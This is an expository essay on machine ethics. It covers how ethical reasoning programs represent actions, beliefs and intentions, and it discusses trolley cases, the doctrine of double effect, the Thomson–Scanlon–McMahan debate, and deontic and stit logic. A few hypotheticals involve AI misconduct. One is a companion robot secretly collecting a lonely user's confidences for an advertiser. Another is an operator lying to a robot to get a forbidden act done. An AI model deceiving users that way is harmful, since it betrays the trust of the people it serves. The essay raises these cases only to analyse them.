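# Will, Intention and Action in Ethical Reasoning Systems, and the Logics That Represent Them

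## What an ethical reasoning system represents

An ethical reasoning system is a computer program that derives verdicts such as "permissible", "forbidden" or "obligatory" from explicit premises. The act it judges may be a person's or the program's own next move. Such programs belong to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how machines should behave toward people and each other. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched the literature and found 48 machines that someone had built or described in enough detail to build. Some newer proposals place symbolic logic on top of neural networks. *NAEL* (2025) does this with separate logics for duties, differing social standpoints and uncertainty, and *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a "reason-based neuro-symbolic architecture".

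### What goes in and what comes out

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a case small enough to set out almost whole. A smart home has a fire in it, at night. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both, or do neither. Its ethical reasoner, a program named Juno, works from a model with these entries:

| Entry | Content in the smart home |
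| --- | --- |
| Actions | turn the lights on; attempt an evacuation |
| Background facts | there is a fire |
| Mechanisms | people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight; people leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see; people are safe if they leave or if there is no danger |
| Utilities | −1 for the lights being on (they use electricity); +10 for people being safe |
| Intended consequences | of the evacuation attempt: that people leave; of turning on the lights: that the lights are on |

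For each choice open to the house, Juno uses the mechanisms to work out which consequences would follow, then tests the result against an ethical principle and outputs "permissible" or "impermissible". The principle here was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a side effect when it would not be as an end or a means. Juno can apply other principles to the same kind of model, and they need not use all of it. For example, a principle that only added up utilities would not use the last row of the table.

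An ethical reasoning system can rank options instead of giving a yes or no, and a ranking is more useful when every option breaks some rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, a program that receives candidate plans from a separate planner, each with a note of the ethical principles it involves. Ethan ranks the plans by how bad their violations are, and picks a plan that violates a principle only when every other option is worse. An ethical reasoner can advise a person or be part of a larger agent, as what *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) calls an "ethical supervisor", which keeps the agent's actions within a set of moral prescriptions.

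### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

Many machines behave acceptably without representing any ethical information. The usual way to distinguish them from machines that do is a typology of ethical agents that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and restated for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). The weakest kind, the ethical impact agent, only needs to have good or bad effects, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is near, though neither contains any premise about honesty or the value of life. An explicit ethical agent works with ethical information itself, applying general principles to varied situations and resolving conflicts between them. A full ethical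 agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, and Moor's main example is an adult human.

An ethical reasoning system is an explicit ethical agent in this sense. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, and that an explicit agent may only "act as if it had" general principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that Moor never defines an agent, so it is unclear whether an autopilot is one. They quote a stricter definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, on which only something capable of intentional mental states counts, and then avoid the word by writing "ethical machine" instead. The typology has stayed in use despite this objection, and Czyszczoń (2025) tested it against the European Union's AI Act.

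Moor reserves consciousness and free will for full ethical agents. A chess program has neither, but it plays good chess because it receives the information it needs and processes it well. Moor thinks ethics could work the same way. If he is right, someone building an ethical reasoner still has to determine what information it needs, and in particular whether that includes anything about what agents intend.

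### Three kinds of premise

Some of a reasoner's premises are moral. In the smart home example, these are the utilities and the principle. The factual premises come in three kinds, and the example of a hospital window shows how they differ.

"The window is shut" is a fact about the world, as are causal facts such as that a shut window keeps out noise. "The nurse shut the window" is a fact about what an agent does. It entails that the window is shut, but the wind could have shut it instead. "The nurse shut the window so that nobody would hear the patient calling" is a fact about what the agent intends. A nurse who shut the window to keep out a draught would make the same movement and muffle the same calls, but with a different intention.

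Premises about the will belong with this last kind. In Kantian ethics the will is the capacity to decide how to act on principles, so a premise about the will states the agent's maxim, the principle behind the act, such as "when patients are a nuisance, I will make sure that nobody hears them, to save myself trouble." A maxim is general as well as purposeful, so one can apply Kant's best-known test to it, which is whether everybody could act on it.

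Juno's model has separate entries for the first two kinds of fact and for purposes, but none for a maxim.

### Having an intention and representing one

"Intention" is ambiguous when the agent is a machine. *Having* an intention will mean here that the system stores a goal and that the goal steers what it does. *Representing* an intention means that the ethical reasoner has a statement available as a premise, such as "I am doing this in order to bring that about". (Intentionality, on Moor's list, is a wider notion. Philosophers use it for the property of being about something, which beliefs have as much as intentions do.)

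A machine can have a goal without representing it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a robot that moved about pursuing its goals and every few seconds called a separate "consequence engine", which held a model of the world and of the robot, including its controller. Without the engine, the robot would still have its goals, but it would have no description of itself to reason from. Even with the engine, a simulation of the controller may only predict where the robot will go and who will get hurt. To supply a premise about intention, the model would also have to mark which predicted results the robot is aiming for.

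The smart home shows the reverse. Its model contains the statement that people leaving is the intended consequence of the evacuation attempt, because a programmer typed it in. Nothing in the model connects this statement to whatever makes the house start an evacuation. If the controller emptied the building to save on heating, the statement and the reasoner's use of it would stay the same, and the verdict would rest on a falsehood. A proof that the program applies its principle correctly would not expose the error, since such a proof takes the model's statements as given.

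Users' descriptions also cause confusion. Moor points out that people readily explain a word processor by its beliefs and goals, saying that it corrects a word because it "wants" the spelling right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. It predicts the program's behaviour well enough, but it doesn't show that the program stores such a goal or contains a statement about one. A reasoner that judges other people's acts needs to represent their intentions but doesn't need intentions of its own.

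### Possible worlds and the plain obligation operator

Someone has to give "ought" a precise meaning before a program can derive anything about what ought to happen. The standard way to do this is based on the logic of necessity.

A possible world is one complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. A modal operator is an expression added to the front of a sentence p to make a new sentence, whose truth depends on p's truth value across a range of worlds. "Necessarily p", written □p, is true when p is true in every world that counts as possible. "Possibly p", written ◇p, is true when p is true in at least one such world. Each operator can be defined using the other. For example, ◇p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, where ¬ means "not".

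The obligation operator, written O here, works the same way over a narrower range. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents as the standard system, each world i has a set of acceptable worlds, those in which everything obligatory at i holds. Then:

- Op ("it ought to be that p") is true at i when p holds in all the worlds acceptable from i.
- p is permissible when it holds in at least one of them, which is to say ¬O¬p.
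- p is forbidden when it holds in none, which is to say O¬p.

The system requires at least one world to be acceptable relative to each world i. This rules out conflicting obligations, because if Op and O¬p were both true at i, p and ¬p would both hold in that acceptable world. The system rightly does not require i to be acceptable relative to itself, since people break obligations and "it ought to be that p" should not imply p.

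The operator is also closed under entailment, so if p entails q, then Op entails Oq. Sometimes this is the result we want. If the patient ought to get two tablets, the patient ought to get at least one. But suppose it ought to be that the patient is treated for pneumonia. If treating someone for pneumonia entails that the person has pneumonia, then closure gives the unintended conclusion that it ought to be that the patient has pneumonia.

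Another limitation is that a statement of what ought to be the case may not identify who should act. Take "it ought to be that the patient is treated", written Ot. A nurse, a doctor and a robot are on the ward, and there are three acceptable worlds, with a different one of them treating the patient in each. Ot is true because the patient is treated in all three worlds. "It ought to be that the robot treats the patient" is false because the robot does so in only one, and the same goes for the nurse and the doctor. If the nurse, the doctor and the robot all do nothing, a reasoner equipped with Ot can derive that something that ought to be the case is not, but it cannot derive that the robot should do anything or that anyone in particular has failed.

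Restricting the acceptable worlds to the one where the robot acts does not fully solve the problem. It makes "It ought to be that the robot treats the patient" true, but that sentence still describes a desirable state of affairs, and it might be the nurse's job to bring it about by switching the robot on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent is required for what people ought to do but not for what ought to be. Logicians have responded by adding operators for agency, including stit, short for "seeing to it that".

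### Switch, push and loop

Three imaginary cases set out in *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) will serve as test inputs. Thomson starts from Philippa Foot's earlier example of a trolley driver whose brakes fail.

In *switch*, a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track if a bystander does nothing. The bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

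In *push*, there is no side track. The bystander is on a footbridge above the line, next to a very heavy man. If the bystander shoves him off the bridge into the trolley's path, the trolley kills him, but his body stops it and the five live.

*Loop* is like *Switch*, except that the side track curves back to the main one, so a diverted trolley would hit the five from the other side. The trolley doesn't reach them because the one person on the side track is heavy enough to stop it.

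In each case, if the bystander acts, one person dies and five are saved. The cases differ in how the five are saved. To show the difference, Thomson imagines that the one person vanishes just before the bystander acts. The bystander can then still save the five in switch, but not in push or loop.

A program needs this difference in its mechanisms. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, encode the switch case with one action, a survival variable for each of the six people, an equation for each variable, and a separate entry for the agent's goal, which is that the five survive. Merging the five into one variable and adding another for the trolley hitting the one person, all three cases fit the same notation, where ":=" means "is true exactly when":

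| Case | The one is hit | The five live | The one lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | hit := divert | five_live := divert | one_lives := ¬hit |
| Push | hit := push | five_live := hit | one_lives := ¬hit |
| Loop | hit := divert | five_live := hit | one_lives := ¬hit |

The switch and loop cases differ only in the equation for the five people. The goal entry can be the same in every row, and it can also change while the equations stay the same. For example, a bystander who diverts the trolley because the person on the side track is an enemy has a different goal, but every equation in the switch row still holds.

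## Deciding whether the verdict depends on intention

A bystander who diverts the trolley to kill an enemy saves the same five people as one who only wants to save them. Whether a reasoner should treat the two bystanders differently depends on its task. It might have to judge whether diverting the trolley is permissible, which is where philosophers disagree most, or how much blame the bystander deserves afterwards. An agent can also use a record of its own intentions without judging anybody, for example to stick to a plan or to avoid making promises it is going to break. A program can need intentions for one of these tasks and not for another.

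### Two cars and a dog

The usual argument that permissibility depends on intention compares two agents who do the same thing in the same circumstances with the same results, but with different intentions. If one acts permissibly and the other doesn't, then actions, circumstances and outcomes alone can't determine the verdict.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describe two self-driving cars with the same utility function and the same available actions. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can in normal driving. Each car then has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hold that the first car's act complies with the doctrine of double effect and the second car's does not. They conclude that anyone checking a system against the doctrine needs access to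 its intentions at all times. They argue that knowing its utilities is not enough, since most people would value winning a million dollars without intending to win it.

The older version of the argument comes from the ethics of war. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) compares two pilots fighting for a just cause. They make the same movements and drop the same bombs on a military facility, which also destroys the children's hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber hits the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. McMahan thinks the terror bomber acts impermissibly. He says nearly all moral philosophers accepted the relevance of intention until about forty years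 before he wrote, but as an editor of *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he saw submissions from junior philosophers that dismissed double effect in a footnote.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the premise that the two verdicts differ. The cars are an awkward example to support that premise, because the second car's only alternative to hitting the dog is to hit the human. An ethical supervisor that blocked every act failing the doctrine would stop the second car from swerving towards the dog. If it also blocked hitting the human, the car would have no permissible option, although the first car has one in the same position.

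### Looking at the reasons instead of the motive

*Self-Defense* (Thomson, 1991) raises this kind of difficulty for the doctrine of double effect. A pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital asks whether he may. An adviser who accepted the doctrine would have to answer that it depends on what the pilot would intend. Thomson finds this absurd, because the pilot should decide by thinking about the factory, the hospital and the war rather than by "looking inward" for his own intention.

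Thomson's other case is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Asked whether he may give it to her, Thomson answers "Surely yes", because she needs it to live. Thomson draws the general conclusion that the intention with which people would do something is irrelevant to whether they may do it. In her view, Alfred is still gravely at fault, even though he does no wrong in giving his wife the drug. The reverse is also possible, since someone with a complete excuse does wrong without being at fault.

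If that is right, we need to explain why intention has seemed to matter to so many people. T. M. Scanlon offers an explanation in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, a two-part symposium with Jonathan Dancy. People use the same moral principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how somebody decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise because breaking it is profitable. Looking back, we might say that he was wrong to treat his own profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he shouldn't take the more profitable course, we would have said "because you promised", without mentioning his motive. Scanlon thinks believers in double effect mistake a fault in the agent's reasoning for what makes the act wrong.

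Scanlon treats the bombing cases the same way. The laws of war permit deadly force only for a military objective, with precautions and proportionate civilian losses. A munitions factory is a military objective and a frightened population isn't, so a raid that only kills civilians has no justification, whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys the factory and also frightens the population is permissible if it would be permissible as a raid on the factory alone.

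Scanlon gives a similar account of a hospital case. Doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients when the same amount would save only one sicker patient. They may not withhold the drug from that patient so that his organs become available for five others, and everyone he discussed the case with agreed. Scanlon explains the difference by the exceptions to the duty to treat the patient, rather than by the tempting claim that the doctors in the second case would intend his death. He says that other people's need for the drug is an exception but their need for the patient's organs is not, because each person has a special claim over his or her own body.

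A program based on Scanlon's account would need mechanisms detailed enough to show where each benefit comes from, and moral premises about which benefits can justify which harms. It would not need to represent the agent's purpose. It would check whether a sufficient justification for the act *exists*, while a program using double effect would also check whether the agent *is acting on* one. Sparing the human is a sufficient justification for hitting the dog, and it is available to both cars, so the program based on his account would permit both to hit the dog.

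Intention can still affect the verdict indirectly. Scanlon describes someone who tells a close friend about her plans to run for office, while the friend secretly intends to run for the same post. It is wrong for the friend to let her go on talking, but the wrong consists in exploiting her false belief. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, reports that Scanlon's later book, *Moral Dimensions*, adds that a bad intention can also matter as evidence about what the agent will do next. McMahan points out that someone might also have promised to act only with a certain intention. A program that could not represent intentions would get all of these cases wrong, even if Scanlon is right about everything else.

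### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

McMahan doesn't think anyone has to look inward to find out whether an act is permissible. People who sincerely want to know usually have no settled intention until they get the answer. The terror bomber already has one, and he may want to know whether he can drop the bombs with that intention. It isn't strange to tell him that he can't.

McMahan distinguishes Alfred's giving his wife the medicine, which is permissible, from his giving it to her with the intention of killing her, which is not. Thomson had stipulated that Alfred will give it to her only in order to kill her, so this seems to forbid him to give it, and she would die without it. McMahan answers that permissibility depends on the options Alfred has, and that these include giving it with a decent intention even if he is unwilling to. But Alfred thinks the medicine is poison, so he has no decent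 reason he could act on. McMahan replies that "permissible" is ambiguous, because an act can be permissible given the facts and impermissible given what the agent believes or what the evidence suggests. Whether or not this saves the doctrine, it matters to anyone building a reasoner, because a program that doesn't record which sense of "permissible" it uses can derive both that Alfred's act is permissible and that it is not.

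McMahan also denies that we should stop people from doing things that are impermissible only because of their intentions. If the medicine were so rare and expensive that Alfred had no duty to give it away, McMahan would encourage him to give it anyway, even though Alfred would believe he was committing murder. Likewise, a commander may send a skilled pilot who will bomb in order to cause terror if the only other pilot is well-meaning but would probably miss. This brings McMahan much closer to Thomson's view. An ethical supervisor's relation to the car is roughly like the commander's relation to the pilot, so by McMahan's reasoning the supervisor should let the dog-hating car hit the dog.

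McMahan also argues, against Frances Kamm, that the objection proves too much. Kamm denies that the terror bomber's victims have a right not to be bombed for a bad reason. In McMahan's example, a murderer is about to kill an innocent man, and you could stop her only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. You are permitted to let the man die. But his organs could save several people and the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the man first, breaking your bones anyway. He would have died at the same time if you hadn't. It still seems wrong to kill him, and the explanation has to mention that you killed him instead of letting him die, which is a fact about you. McMahan concludes that facts about the agent can affect permissibility even when they make no difference to the victim. That seems right, but it doesn't show that intention is one of those facts. Whether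 someone killed or let die is a fact about action, and a program could represent it without representing any intention.

The loop case is more evenly balanced. Thomson thinks it is permissible to divert the trolley there, and if so, using the person's death as a means can't be what makes pushing the man off the bridge wrong. McMahan has never shared that intuition. Suppose that after throwing the switch, the bystander finds she has time to free the person on the side track. In the switch case, she would clearly have to free him. In the loop case, she needs his body there to stop the trolley, but McMahan thinks she must free him anyway. If so, it is hard to see how she could have been allowed to send the trolley at him.

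Lillehammer raises a different objection. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the first round. It is true and would have come out eventually, but the speaker says it purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks this is wrong because it is deliberate humiliation, and that no deeper explanation is needed. He adds the case of a bomber who kills civilians just to exterminate them. Most of the literature compares harm as a means with harm as a side effect, so even if Scanlon were completely right about that comparison, it would still be open whether it matters that someone harms people as an end. The dog-hating car is more like this bomber than like the terror bomber, since killing the dogs is its goal and not a means to something else. But unlike the extermination, its swerve also has an independent justification.

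FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, thinks Thomson has misunderstood how intention enters the doctrine. He reformulates it using the distinction between a type of act and a token, or particular performance, so that permissibility no longer depends on the individual agent's character. If we are assessing a type, such as "bombing a factory in order to destroy it", a program could do this without knowing anything about the pilot. Doing so would be close to answering Scanlon's question of whether some sufficient justification exists. Wołk observes that Scanlon's target is in any case an absolutist version of the doctrine, in which permissibility depends solely on intention.

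None of these replies explains why intention should matter so much. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that critics miss the explanation because they detach the doctrine from the natural-law tradition it came from. That tradition has an absolute rule against intentionally damaging basic goods such as life, health and friendship. The rule can't cover side effects, because nobody could obey a rule that did. Even declining a dinner invitation in order to finish a paper slightly damages a friendship. Moschella also argues that choosing something makes it part of who a person is, while merely accepting a side effect does not.

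Only part of Moschella's case for the doctrine applies to software. The point about obedience applies easily to machines, since a robot that treats one patient first keeps another waiting, but the point about character depends on a capacity for free choice that few people would attribute to a route planner.

For a program choosing its next act, Thomson and Scanlon seem to have the stronger argument. McMahan's replies show that it can be sensible to say "the pilot acted impermissibly", but they don't give the program a reason to pick a different option.

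### Goals that someone can inspect and change

Another argument in Scanlon's book applies much better to people than to machines. According to Lillehammer's summary, Scanlon holds that questions of permissibility arise only for alternatives an agent can choose between. People can choose whether to drop a bomb, but they can't choose what to see as a reason for dropping it, any more than they can choose what to believe, so their reasons can't make the act impermissible.

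Both critics reject this even for people. Lillehammer asks why someone who finds two aims equally reasonable couldn't simply pick one. McMahan imagines a man who could easily save a stranger. The only reason to save her is that she needs help, and the man doesn't think this counts as a reason. On Scanlon's premise he couldn't choose to save her, so it wouldn't be wrong to let her die, which McMahan takes to be absurd.

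With a machine, the premise may be false. Some planners take as input an explicit goal that an engineer can read and replace. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord contrast these with black boxes that take in observations and output actions. A black box could report its intention in words, but the verdict would then depend on whether the report was honest. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a definition of intention that someone can test from behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by acting if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If the first car swerves in order to spare the human, then braking would be just as good for it if braking were also guaranteed to spare the human.

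So "looking inward" need not be strange for a machine, since it might just mean reading a file. If a car can edit its own goals, then it really does have McMahan's extra option, which is to delete the goal of killing dogs and then hit the dog.

But if the car has half a second and no time to edit anything, it should still hit the dog. This is Alfred's case again, and being able to read the goal makes no difference to it. Access to goals matters more to the engineer deciding whether to put a car with that goal on the road. The engineer obviously shouldn't, and Scanlon can agree, because the goal predicts what the car will do to dogs when no human is in danger. This suggests two separate checks. The first examines goals before deployment and after any change. The second examines acts, and ignores the goal unless it bears on the act in one of the indirect ways Scanlon allows. As with the smart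 home, the first check is useless if the recorded goal isn't the one that drives the controller.

A similar issue comes up with autonomous weapons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that it would be wrong to deploy them even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do, because they can't act for the right reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that soldiers often don't act for the right reasons either, and that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. McMahan's version of double effect fits this reply because it requires only that people not act for wrongful reasons. He accepts, for example, refraining from theft purely out of fear of prison. A weapon with no motives can't violate that requirement, though it may violate others.

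### What people judge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's more practical argument for including intention is that people judge in line with double effect and will expect machines to do the same. They cite Hauser and colleagues (2007), who put 19 trolley problems to a large number of participants online. About 85% of people judged it permissible to divert the trolley in a case like switch, and 12% to push the man in a case like push. In a loop case where the man's body stops the trolley, 56% approved, compared with 72% in a loop case where a heavy object stops it and the man happens to be standing in front of the object. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the pattern held regardless of people's backgrounds, their ethical views, or the order in which they saw the problems.

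The two loop cases are the better test because they differ in little except whether the man's death is a means or a side effect. Responses to them differed by 16 percentage points. The gap between switch and push was 73 points, so most of it must come from something else, and shoving a person is an obvious candidate. Cushman and colleagues (2006) tested the possible factors separately and found that people judged harm to be worse when it was a means rather than a side effect, when it came from an action rather than an omission, and when it involved physical contact. People generally mentioned action and contact when they explained their judgements, but not the distinction between means and side effects. A developer who collected moral rules by asking people for them would probably miss this distinction.

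These experiments don't test matched pairs like the two cars. The agent wants to save the five in every case, and the cases differ in how the five survive. A program could reproduce the results from the equations for switch, push and loop, without any entry for a goal. Moschella reports an objection by the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff that the standard contrasts, including the two bombers, usually vary more than the agent's intent. When Steinhoff holds everything else constant, he sees no difference in permissibility. This is one philosopher's judgment, not a survey, but it concerns the matched cases needed to test whether intent matters.

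There is also evidence that people hold robots to a different standard. Malle and colleagues (2015) gave participants a dilemma of this kind with either a human or a robot as the central actor, and asked them to judge that actor for acting or for doing nothing. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed it more when it did not. This is a problem for the argument from public expectations, because people who approve of a human refusing to sacrifice anyone as a means might approve less of a robot that does the same.

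### Blame, and agents without minds

Thomson holds that intention does not affect whether an act is permissible, but she has no doubt that Alfred's intention makes him blameworthy. Lillehammer explains that, for Scanlon, to blame people is to judge that their reasons for acting reveal attitudes that impair their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to them accordingly. For example, one might come to treat a friendship as an arrangement of mutual convenience. People can be blamed in this sense even for permissible acts. Scanlon's example is a mafioso who pays for his meal one day because he feels like showing off. He does what he ought to, but with no respect for his host. A program that assigned blame from a list of actions and outcomes would treat him as an ordinary customer.

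Whether a machine itself could be to blame is a separate dispute. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue for what they call "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In their view, whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features chosen to describe it. A care robot described by its circuits is a mechanism, but they would call it an agent when it is described by the requests it answers, the things it does unprompted and the way it adapts its own rules. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. They separate accountability from responsibility. In the passage that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, an agent is accountable for something if it "is the source of" that thing and the thing can be morally evaluated. To be responsible as well,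 the agent must "show the right intentional states".

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, disagrees about who counts as a moral agent. She finds that computer systems meet four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency but cannot meet the other. They have no mental states, and even if someone construed them as having some, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. But because computer systems have intentionality, she distinguishes them from rocks and rivers and counts them as moral entities, though not as moral agents.

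This disagreement is partly about a label. Floridi and Sanders withhold responsibility from a system that lacks the right intentional states, and Johnson withholds moral agency from it for much the same reason. The standards differ in what a system would have to represent. A log of which agent did what, and with what effects, is enough for accountability. Responsibility in Floridi and Sanders's sense also requires the agent's intentions. No stored goal would meet Johnson's standard, because she requires freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* records continuing disagreement about whether responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can bear it. It adds that people and machines often share a task, which makes it hard to trace a harm to any one of them.

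A robot has everyday reasons to judge the intentions of the people around it, whatever its own status. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that belongs to someone other than its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, but a robot that believes everything it hears will demolish it if the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. Briggs also considers a robot that stops believing operators as soon as they give a forbidden order. Nobody can fool it, but it is useless to an honest user who forgot which tower was which.

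To tell the honest user from the villain, Briggs's robot would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. It could start by saying that going straight ahead will knock the tower over, and see whether the operator apologises. To do this, it needs to represent the operator's beliefs as well as their intentions.

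### An agent's record of its own intentions

Even if Thomson and Scanlon are completely right about permissibility, an agent that makes promises still needs to know what it intends. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) uses the example of Karli, who gets travel money from her friend Jan by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. Her words and the transfer of money could be exactly the same in an honest loan, but her promise is false because of what she intends. A scheduling assistant about to write "you'll have the report by noon" can apply a rule against false promises only if it can compare the sentence with what it has committed itself to doing. Predicting whether the report will arrive isn't enough, because an honest promiser may fail to deliver and Karli might end up repaying Jan.

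To avoid deception, a system has to represent a little more. In another of Scanlon's cases, a man tells his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but is planning to turn them into a comic novel. A companion robot that listened to a lonely user while collecting material for an advertiser could be in the friend's position. To notice the deception, it would have to represent both its own goal and the user's mistaken belief about that goal.

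A planner also needs a record of intentions, for practical reasons. A hospital robot that has agreed to bring blood to a ward at three o'clock shouldn't accept a job at the other end of the building at five to three. To avoid this, it has to store the delivery as something it is going to do and check new requests against it. If the robot also has an ethical reasoner, the planner and the reasoner should share one record. Otherwise the reasoner may assess an intention that the planner has already dropped.

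### What each theory requires

Whether a program needs to represent intention depends on the ethical theory, and can vary within one. An act consequentialist holds that the right act is the one with the best results, so the program needs the available actions and their outcomes. But McMahan notes that many consequentialists could accept that an act done with a bad intention is itself a worse state of affairs than the same act done without it. On that view, the program must also count the intention as an outcome. Under rule-based duties, the need to represent intention depends on how the rule is worded. "Do not break into houses" concerns an action, while "do not make promises you intend to break" also concerns an intention.

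Olson objects to rules about actions alone because they can't distinguish a company that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does it for public relations. Thomson could reply that both companies act permissibly but only one deserves admiration. Kantian ethics needs the purpose for a different reason. In the interpretation Olson formalises, the test is whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way, so the test can't be applied without a purpose.

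In the table, "belief" covers what the agent foresees, and "will" covers other standing commitments as well as maxims.

| Theory or task | Action | Belief | Intention | Will |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act consequentialism | Yes, with outcomes | Only if the verdict is relative to what the agent believes | Only if intentions have value or disvalue themselves | No |
| Rule-based duties | Yes | If the rule mentions it, as a rule against lying does | If the rule mentions it, as a rule against false promises does | No |
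| Double effect | Yes, with outcomes and mechanisms | Yes, to identify foreseen effects | Yes | No |
| Kantian ethics | Yes | Yes, that the act will serve the purpose | Yes, as the purpose in the maxim | Yes |
| Virtue ethics | Yes, over many occasions | Yes | Yes, including the reasons acted on | Yes, as settled character |
| Blame | Yes | Yes, to separate mistakes from malice | Yes | Disputed: Johnson requires freedom, Scanlon does not |

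## Representing action and choice

Whichever ethical theory a reasoner uses, it has to represent what agents do, but the plain obligation operator O has no place for an agent. Stit logic, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in a series of papers in the 1980s, adds a place for the agent. They proposed "the agent sees to it that", followed by a result, as the standard form for sentences about action, so "the nurse shut the window" becomes "the nurse saw to it that the window was shut".

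### Moments, histories and choice cells

The logic represents time as a tree. Agents make their choices at *moments*, which are points in the tree. The tree branches only towards the future, so each moment has one past but may have many futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. Several histories can pass through the same moment and differ in what happens next, so a sentence is true or false only relative to both a moment and a history. For example, "The patient will recover" may be true at a moment on one history and false at the same moment on another.

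An agent's options at a moment divide the histories passing through that moment into *choice cells*, with each history in exactly one cell. By taking an option, the agent rules out every history outside that option's cell. Other agents and chance usually determine which of the remaining histories comes about.

Suppose a patient is due one tablet. A robot and a nurse decide at the same moment, without seeing each other, whether to give it. Leaving out everything else, there are four histories:

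| | Nurse gives | Nurse doesn't give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot gives** | h1: two tablets | h2: one tablet |
| **Robot doesn't give** | h3: one tablet | h4: no tablet |

The robot's choice cells are the rows and the nurse's are the columns.

Stit models have to meet two more conditions. The first, independence of agents, requires that whichever cell you pick for each agent, at least one history lies in all the cells you picked. In the table, this means that no box is empty, so the robot can't take away one of the nurse's options by what it does at the same moment. The second, which Rong and Ding (2025) call "no choice between undivided histories" in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, requires two histories that stay together until a later moment to be in the same cell now, because nobody can choose now between futures that separate only later.

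Independence limits what a modeller can count as an option. If a corridor only has room for one robot, "enter the corridor" can't be an option for two robots at once, because no possible outcome has both robots taking it. The modeller has to use a weaker option, such as "drive towards the corridor", and let the result depend on both robots.

### Two operators for seeing to it

The simplest stit operator takes its name from the logician Brian Chellas. Horty and Belnap defined a stronger one in *The deliberative stit* (1995). Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, give truth conditions for both, which for a robot r come to this:

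- **Chellas:** [r]A is true at a moment on history h when A is true at that moment on every history in the robot's choice cell containing h.
- **Deliberative:** [r dstit: A] is true when [r]A is true and A is also false on at least one history passing through the moment.

Let A be "the patient gets at least one tablet". The robot sees to it that A on h1 and h2, by either definition, because A holds across the robot's whole row and fails on h4. On h3 the patient gets a tablet, but the robot doesn't see to it.

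The operators differ over facts that nobody can change. If the patient was admitted yesterday, that is true on every history, so by the Chellas definition the robot sees to it that the patient was admitted yesterday. The deliberative operator avoids this odd result. If □A now means that A is inevitable (true on every history through the moment), then [r dstit: A] is equivalent to [r]A ∧ ¬□A.

Because the deliberative operator excludes results that were already inevitable, it isn't closed under entailment. "The patient gets a tablet" entails "there is a patient", and a robot that sees to the first also sees to the second under the Chellas definition, but not under the deliberative one, since the patient's existence was already inevitable. This is usually the answer we want, but a programmer can't assume that everything entailed by a deliberate result is itself a deliberate result.

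On h1 the patient gets two tablets, but neither the robot nor the nurse alone sees to it that this happens, because either could have given a tablet without the other doing so. A reasoner that assigned responsibility only to individuals would find nobody responsible for the double dose. Group stit deals with this by intersecting the members' cells. The intersection of the robot's and the nurse's cells contains only h1, so together they see to it that the patient gets two tablets.

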